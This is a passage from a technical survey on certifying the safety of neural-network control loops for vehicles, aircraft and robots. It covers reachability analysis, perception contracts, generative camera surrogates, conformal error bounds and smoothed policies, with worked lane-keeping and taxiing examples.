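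A loop can be safe without per-frame robustness, since the car stopped even though the sign was hidden in nearly half the attacked frames. The runway marking shows that per-frame robustness doesn't guarantee safety either. Safety depends on where an error occurs and how long it lasts. In Chakraborty and Bansal's example, the same prediction error is far more dangerous for a fast drone near a wall than in an empty hallway.

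To find the errors that matter, they work backwards from the unsafe states:

1. They divide the possible positions and headings of the aircraft into a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points. At each point, a flight simulator renders the camera image, and they record the steering command that the network and controller produce.
2. From these commands they compute the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway.
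3. They repeat the calculation for a perfect estimator. A state that is dangerous only with the real network is a failure of vision.

The analysis took about 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. The same method found that an indoor robot's network sometimes planned a path through a wall of one colour but not of another, and often ignored a glass door because the floor was visible through it. The tube is an approximation because the method samples images only at grid points. The method is therefore good at finding failures, but it can't prove that the remaining states are safe.

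### When a bound on each frame is enough

A bound on perception error does carry over to a control loop under two conditions, which Miao and colleagues call a perception contract. Let R be a set of safe states, and let M(x) be the set of estimates the contract allows when the true state is x.

- **Conformance:** for every state x in R and every environment e that the claim covers, the network's estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
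- **Correctness:** from every state x in R, every estimate in M(x) leads to a next state that is also in R.

If the vehicle starts in R, its first estimate is in M(x), so its next state is also in R, and the same holds at every later step. In the lane example with k = 0.7, R is the interval from −0.14 to 0.14, and M(x) contains all estimates within 0.1 of x. The largest possible next deviation is 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.14, so the contract holds. With k = 0.3 and the same interval, the largest next deviation is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.156, which is outside R, so correctness fails although the network conforms.

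A certificate against pixel changes can supply part of the conformance condition. Suppose the estimate is within 0.06 of the truth on every clean frame the camera could take from R, and a certificate shows that an attack of size ε moves the estimate by at most 0.04 on any of these frames. Then |e| ≤ 0.1, and the loop with k = 0.7 stays within 0.14 even if the attacker changes every frame. The methods in the earlier sections provide the 0.04 bound. The 0.06 bound must be established by other evidence, and it has to hold over all of R, not on average over a test set.

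Existing verifiers can cover the whole range of possible inputs to a network that receives a few measurements instead of an image. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, use this to bound the state of a control loop in which an attacker disturbs the measurements at every step, indefinitely. To illustrate their theorem, suppose a plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u starts at zero, and a network chooses u from a measurement y = x + w, where |w| ≤ 0.1. Suppose also that a verifier proves that |u| ≤ 0.1 whenever |y| ≤ 0.3. Commands of this size can push x no further than 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2. The measurement then stays within 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is the range the verifier covered, so the bound holds at every step.

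On a cart that balances a pole, this approach gave a result five times better than one based on the network's Lipschitz constant. The paper also presents an attack that exposed weaknesses extensive random simulation had missed, so surviving many simulated runs does not replace the proof.

With a camera, the possible inputs are the images that the scene can produce, and no formula describes that set. A box in pixel space containing all of them would consist almost entirely of meaningless patterns, so a bound over it would be useless. Researchers therefore usually estimate the perception error from data. *VISION-SLS* (2026) computes a path and a controller together and guarantees safety if its bound on the perception error, which comes from recorded examples, is valid. In a test with a simulated racing car that used 64 laser readings instead of camera images, all its runs were safe, compared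 with 93% for an earlier method.

Miao and colleagues apply a contract in reverse during driving, when the true state is unknown. They work out which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. In the lane example, an estimate of 0.05 could come from any true position between −0.05 and 0.15, so the controller would act as if x were 0.15. They learned the set of possible states from data and tested the method on a simulated car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. The original system had become unsafe in 45 scenarios with different roads and weather. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened the journeys by only 2.8% on average. The researchers attribute the 12 failures to violations of conformance, in which the true state lay outside the learned set.

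## Certifying the control loop itself

A certificate for a control loop is a proof that no allowed starting state ever leads to an unsafe one. A perception contract splits this proof into a condition on the network and a condition on the controller. The more direct approach follows the whole loop forward from the starting states, in five steps:

1. State the property over states. For the taxiing aircraft, the unsafe states are those 10 metres or more from the centreline, and the starting states might be all positions within 8 metres of it with a heading error below 2°.
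2. Model the plant, with a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the command, and with bounds on anything the rule leaves out, such as wind.
3. Use a verifier to bound the network's command over a whole set of states at once. The methods are the same as for norm balls.
4. Combine these bounds with the plant model to get a set that contains every possible next state, and repeat. If no set up to time T touches the unsafe states, the loop is safe until T. If some set leads only back into itself, it is an invariant set, and a loop that starts there is safe for ever.
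5. If a set does touch the unsafe states, refine it by splitting the starting set or tightening the bounds, since the overlap may come from loose bounds and not from the vehicle.

### How the bounds grow from step to step

Each computed set is at least as large as the true one, and any excess carries into the next step. In the lane example of the previous section, the distance from the centre follows x⁺ = 1.2x + u. Suppose a network computes exactly u = −0.7x, and x starts between −1 and 1. A verifier then bounds u between −0.7 and 0.7. If the tool treats the two ranges as unrelated, it includes the case where a car at the right edge steers further right, which this controller never does. The bound on the next state is then 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9, and after ten steps it is 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. The true rule is x⁺ = 0.5x, which brings the car within 0.001 of the centre in the same ten steps.

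The remedy is to keep the command as a function of the state. CROWN bounds the network's output between two linear functions of its input, and a tool can substitute these into the plant model before computing a range, so that 1.2x and −0.7x partly cancel. Everett compares tools of both kinds on a mass moving along a line, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of five neurons. The error in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1.

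| Tool | Network and plant analysed | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | separately | 0.02 s | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | separately | 0.89 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | together | 0.02 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 pieces | together | 0.26 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | together | 43 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 pieces | together | 670 s | 12 |

Analysing the network and the plant together cuts the error by a factor of about 400 without taking longer. For Reach-LP, splitting the starting set into 16 pieces cuts the error by a further factor of about 50.

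### Invariant sets under persistent disturbance

Reachable sets usually cover a limited time. To cover unlimited time, Wang and colleagues look for a range of measurements that the loop never leaves, as in the previous section's example. They first assume that the measurement is zero and compute how far the disturbance could push it. They then assume the computed range instead and repeat the calculation until the new range fits inside the assumed one.

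An unstable plant needs an extra step, because a bound on the size of the command is not enough to keep its state bounded. Wang and colleagues split the command into a linear part, which stabilises the plant, and a remainder, which the verifier bounds. In the lane example, let the measurement be y = x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and let the command be −0.7y + r. Suppose the remainder r is zero at y = 0 and at most 0.02 in size for |y| up to 0.3. The loop is then

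x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.7w + r,

and a car that starts in the centre satisfies |x| ≤ (0.07 + |r|)/0.5. The search takes three rounds:

- Assuming y = 0 gives r = 0, so |x| ≤ 0.14 and |y| ≤ 0.24. This is larger than assumed.
- Assuming |y| ≤ 0.24 gives |r| ≤ 0.02, so |x| ≤ 0.18 and |y| ≤ 0.28. This is also larger than assumed.
- Assuming |y| ≤ 0.28 gives the same bounds again, so the car stays within 0.18 of the centre for ever.

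Wang and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole, using a three-layer network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The attacker could disturb only the measured angle of the pole. A standard method based on the network's Lipschitz constant could certify disturbances only up to 0.014°, however far the pole was allowed to tilt. With a permitted tilt of 0.7°, the new method certified disturbances up to about 0.074°, 5.3 times as large. The older method's Lipschitz constant was estimated by sampling and could have been too low, which would have favoured that method in the comparison. The new method also works when the command is rounded to a few fixed levels, where no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

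Random testing would have made the system look much safer than it is. With disturbances of up to 0.07°, the pole never tilted more than 0.073° in a million random steps, but a sequence of disturbances timed to the loop's resonance tilted it by 0.44°.

These certificates hold for a linear approximation of the cart and pole with no modelling error. In another experiment, the researchers learned the plant model from 100 short simulated runs and estimated its error by refitting it to resampled data. The certified disturbances were almost as large as those certified without modelling error. However, the estimate is only probably an upper bound on the model's true error, so the guarantee is no more reliable than the estimate.

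### A generator in place of the camera

When the control loop includes a camera, the verifier has no formula for the images a given state can produce. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues replace the camera with a network that produces images.

They trained a conditional generative adversarial network for the taxiing Cessna. Its generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two latent variables, numbers that represent everything else that changes the image, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. They trained a second network to distinguish the generated images from real ones, and trained the generator to produce images that the second network classifies as real. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs, which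 existing verifiers can handle.

The images had to be tiny, so the controller takes a greyscale picture of 8 × 16 pixels made from a much larger camera image. It estimates the distance p in metres and the heading error θ in degrees, and steers by −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees. The researchers first trained a convolutional generator, then trained a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, to imitate the generator.

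To verify the loop, Katz and colleagues divided the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For every cell, a verifier with branch and bound computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all allowed latent values. The plant model then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. They used this map of cells to check two properties:

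- To check that the aircraft stays on the runway, they marked every cell beyond the edges, then every cell that could lead to a marked one, and so on until nothing changed. The aircraft never leaves the runway from an unmarked cell.
- To check that it moves towards the centre, they followed the cells forward from all positions on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°.

The first check proved the aircraft safe from any position on the runway as long as its heading error was reasonably small. It left some cells undecided where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, and there it probably cannot turn in time. In the second check, the reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to a small region around the centreline and stayed there, so that region is an invariant set.

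### What the generator leaves out

Both results hold for every image the generator can produce, and their value for a real aircraft depends on how well those images match the camera's. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch, starting about 300 metres down the runway. The guarantee doesn't cover a misleading marking elsewhere, like the one that drew the aircraft off course in Chakraborty and Bansal's simulations. It also doesn't cover other weather or times of day, which Katz and colleagues leave to later work. Because the generator produced odd images near the limits of both latent variables, they narrowed each range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the latent square from the proof.

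They tested the match by measuring recall. For a real image o taken in state s, a verifier finds the latent values z that bring the generated image G(z, s) closest to it:

distance = min over z of ‖G(z, s) − o‖₂.

Recall at r is the share of real images whose distance is at most r. It showed that another generator they had trained left out large parts of the centreline dashes. But they computed recall on the training images. Also, few real images exactly match a generated one, so the proof strictly covers almost none of the camera's images.

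Norm-ball certificates could close part of this gap. If the steering angle can change by at most L for each unit of ℓ2 distance between images, widening every cell's steering range by L × r extends the proof to all real images within r of a generated one. Katz and colleagues suggested combining the generator with noise perturbations but did not try it. Recall measured on a sample of real images would still not show whether some unsampled image lies further than r from every generated one.

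A geometric model of the camera can replace the generator if the scene is simple enough to describe exactly. The guarantee then depends on the geometry being right. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) takes a geometric approach. Katz and colleagues object that complicated real scenes often have no exact map from state to image.

### Composing and unrolling control steps

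Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the taxiing proof loses precision in two places. The proof combines the largest heading error in a cell with the largest steering angle, as in the example where the bound grew to 613. It also rounds the reachable set up to whole cells after every step, and the next step starts from the larger set.

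To reduce the first loss, they added the plant model to the network, so that the verifier bounds the next state instead of the command. This failed on the aircraft with α,β-CROWN because the early bounds on the steering angle were wide enough to include 90°, where the tangent in the plant model is infinite. They instead used nnenum, which tracks exactly how outputs depend on inputs, with a linear approximation of the plant and a bound on the approximation's error.

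They unroll the loop to reduce the rounding. Two copies of the generator, controller and plant form one larger network that maps a state to the state two steps later, and the tool rounds only once for both steps. Each copy gets its own latent variables because the surroundings may change between frames.

Starting from a single cell, the original method reached 55 cells after two steps, composition alone reached 40, and composition with unrolling reached 25. The final invariant sets contained 661, 383 and 240 cells, respectively. Whether a proof succeeds can depend on these tighter bounds. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only composition with unrolling could show that the aircraft stays on the runway. Computation time rose from 51 hours to 3,955.

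Cai and colleagues also verified an emergency braking system whose state is the vehicle's speed and its distance from a stopped car. One version uses a convolutional network, and the other uses transformer layers and colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for the convolutional version at three control rates, on a grid of 100 × 100 cells.

| Control rate | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
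|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per second | 34.6% | 0% | 3.8% | 26.7% | 38.7% |
| 10 per second | 35.2% | 3.9% | 28.9% | 57.4% | 7.4% |
| 5 per second | 36.2% | 28.6% | 58.8% | 60.4% | 3.5% |

The zero in the first row is due to rounding. One cell covers distances from 59.4 to 60 metres and speeds below 0.3 metres per second. A car in this cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step of 0.05 seconds, but that is enough to touch the next cell, and the tool then treats the whole of that next cell as reachable. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the tool reports a possible collision with the obstacle, although a car at that speed could have moved only 1.5 metres.

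The share of cells that can be proved safe depends mostly on how much time passes between two roundings. With a tenth of a second between roundings, the share is 3.8% for two steps at 20 steps per second and 3.9% for one step at 10 per second. Slower control therefore makes the proof easier, although it makes the driving slightly worse.

At 10 steps per second, verification of the transformer version left 7.8% of cells undecided after 3,609 hours of computation. These networks are among the largest in this line of work, but the range of images verified is very narrow. The generator draws its four latent variables from a standard normal distribution, while the verification covers only values within 0.01 of zero. All four variables fall in that range in about four of every billion random draws, so the proof covers little more than one typical picture for each distance.

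Both systems also have only two state variables. For a vehicle with six state variables, a grid with 128 divisions per variable would have more than four trillion cells.

### Control in continuous time

Rounding has the same effect on the aircraft. The original proof assumed one steering command per second, so the aircraft travelled 5 metres between commands. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) varied the rate. The share of the state space that could be verified fell from 90% at one command per second to 76% at ten and 0% at a hundred.

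They then analysed a controller that steers continuously. In each cell they replaced the combined generator and controller with a linear function plus an error range, which turns the loop into differential equations that the reachability tool CORA can handle. Since the aircraft may leave the cell during a time step, the function has to be valid over a larger region. They estimated that region from simulated runs, enlarged it, and checked afterwards that the reachable set stayed inside it. With this method they found 84% of the state space safe.

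That figure remains unproven until a verifier confirms that the network never exceeds the error ranges, which came from sampled outputs. α,β-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm this nor rule it out for about 80% of the cells, even with up to 12 hours per cell for α,β-CROWN. In a few of the other cells, they found violations of around 5%. Widening the ranges by a tenth lowered the safe share only to 83%, but most cells still lacked confirmation.

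### Noise models fitted to recorded data

A generator trained in a simulator reproduces the simulator's clean images, without the noise that a real environment adds. Waite and colleagues (2023) therefore model the ideal sensor and the noise separately, so that they can combine the same sensor model with different noise models.

They first tried this on mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The controller received the true speed and a greyscale image of 20 × 30 pixels. Small networks learned to add blur and change the contrast, and the researchers proved that the car reaches the top for a range of starting positions and noise levels. They had to split the problem with varying contrast into 816 pieces, and each piece took more than 13 hours on average.

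The small racing car was harder to model because when a laser beam is lost to reflection, its reading jumps to the maximum range. A continuous network can produce such a jump only by also producing all the values in between, so the proof would have to cover readings that never occur. Waite and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of 21 laser beams would be lost at each position, and set those readings to the maximum. They then proved that the car, with an added network that filters out the noise, completes a right-hand turn from a range of starting positions. They split the proof into 8,236 parts, which took about three hours each.

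To test the noise model from the proof, the researchers ran four controllers without the filter, both in reality and in a simulation that used the model, and compared the results.

| Controller | Safe real runs | Safe simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 80% | 88% |
| c₂ (the one verified) | 90% | 92% |
| c₃ | 90% | 98% |
| c₄ | 0% | 29% |

The model ranks the worst controller last, but it overestimates the safety of all four, which is a more dangerous error in a safety proof than underestimating it. The researchers had only 115 recorded runs and trained on all of them, which left none for testing. Larger noise models fitted the recordings better but are harder to verify.

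### Statistical bounds on the perception error

Other methods don't model the image at all. They treat perception as the true state plus an error, bound the error from recorded data, and verify the loop for every error within the bound. Conformal prediction supplies such a bound without any assumption about the network. Given n recorded errors and a permitted failure rate α, it returns the k-th smallest error, where

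k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

A new error drawn from the same distribution exceeds this bound with probability at most α. With 999 recorded errors and α = 0.05, the bound is the 950th smallest error.

In a control loop, the bound must hold at every step of a run. If the failure rates of the steps are simply added, keeping the total for a 100-step run at 5% requires α = 0.0005 per step. This takes at least 1,999 recorded runs, and with exactly that number, the bound for each step is the largest recorded error. Bounds this large make the reachable sets grow quickly.

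Waite, Geng and colleagues let the error bound vary with the state instead of with time (*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, 2025). In the lane example with x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.7e, suppose the error e can reach 0.1 in general but only 0.04 when the car is within 0.1 of the centre. The general bound guarantees only that |x| stays below 0.14. With the smaller bound, a car that starts within 0.1 of the centre is at most 0.05 + 0.028 = 0.078 from it at the next step, so the car never leaves that region and eventually stays within about 0.056 of the centre.

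Choosing the regions is difficult because smaller ones contain fewer recorded errors. The method searches for bounds that make the final safety guarantee as tight as possible, and on mountain car it gave tighter guarantees than earlier methods. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng and Waite (2025) choose the regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the divisions of the state space and keeps the best ones. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to shielding, in which a separate component blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state.

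Once the error bound is fixed, the rest of the argument is an ordinary proof, so the final claim holds with the probability attached to the bound. The recorded errors must come from the same distribution as the errors in operation. New weather, a replacement camera or a change to the controller can break this condition, the last because it alters which states the vehicle visits.

### Smoothing a learned policy

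Randomized smoothing also applies to control policies trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to maximize total reward over a run. Smoothing needs neither a plant model nor a bound on the network. The tester simulates many runs with Gaussian noise added to every observation and measures the share p of runs whose total reward reaches a chosen threshold.

The theorem for images does not apply directly. It assumes a fixed change to the input, whereas an attacker in a control loop can choose each change after seeing what the earlier noise and actions led to. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma for such adaptive attackers. If the changes over the whole run have a combined ℓ2 size of at most ε, the share of runs that reach the threshold is still at least

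Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

The limit ε covers the entire run. In a minute of video at 30 frames a second, a total of 0.25 spread evenly over the 1,800 frames allows a change of only 0.006 per frame, equivalent to changing one colour value by 1.5/255. The method therefore suits short runs or occasional attacks better than the persistent disturbances of the cart-pole study.

*CROP* (2021) bounds either the mean or a percentile of the total reward under attack. It can also smooth the policy at each state separately, which gives an absolute lower bound on the total reward. Its tests covered two Atari games, a simulated motorway and the cart-pole task.

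A bound on total reward does not rule out an unsafe run. Suppose a car earns one point for each of 1,000 steps and the run ends if it crashes. A guaranteed mean of 990 points is compatible with 1% of runs crashing at once, and also with every run crashing after 990 steps. The designer can instead give one point to a run that stays safe throughout and none to any other, so that the certificate bounds the probability of a safe run. With no attack, 10,000 simulated runs without a failure show with 99.9% confidence only that this probability is at least 99.93%. Under an attack of total size σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to the observations, the guaranteed probability falls to 98.6%. The guarantee holds only if the deployed policy keeps adding this noise and the simulator matches the real vehicle and its surroundings.
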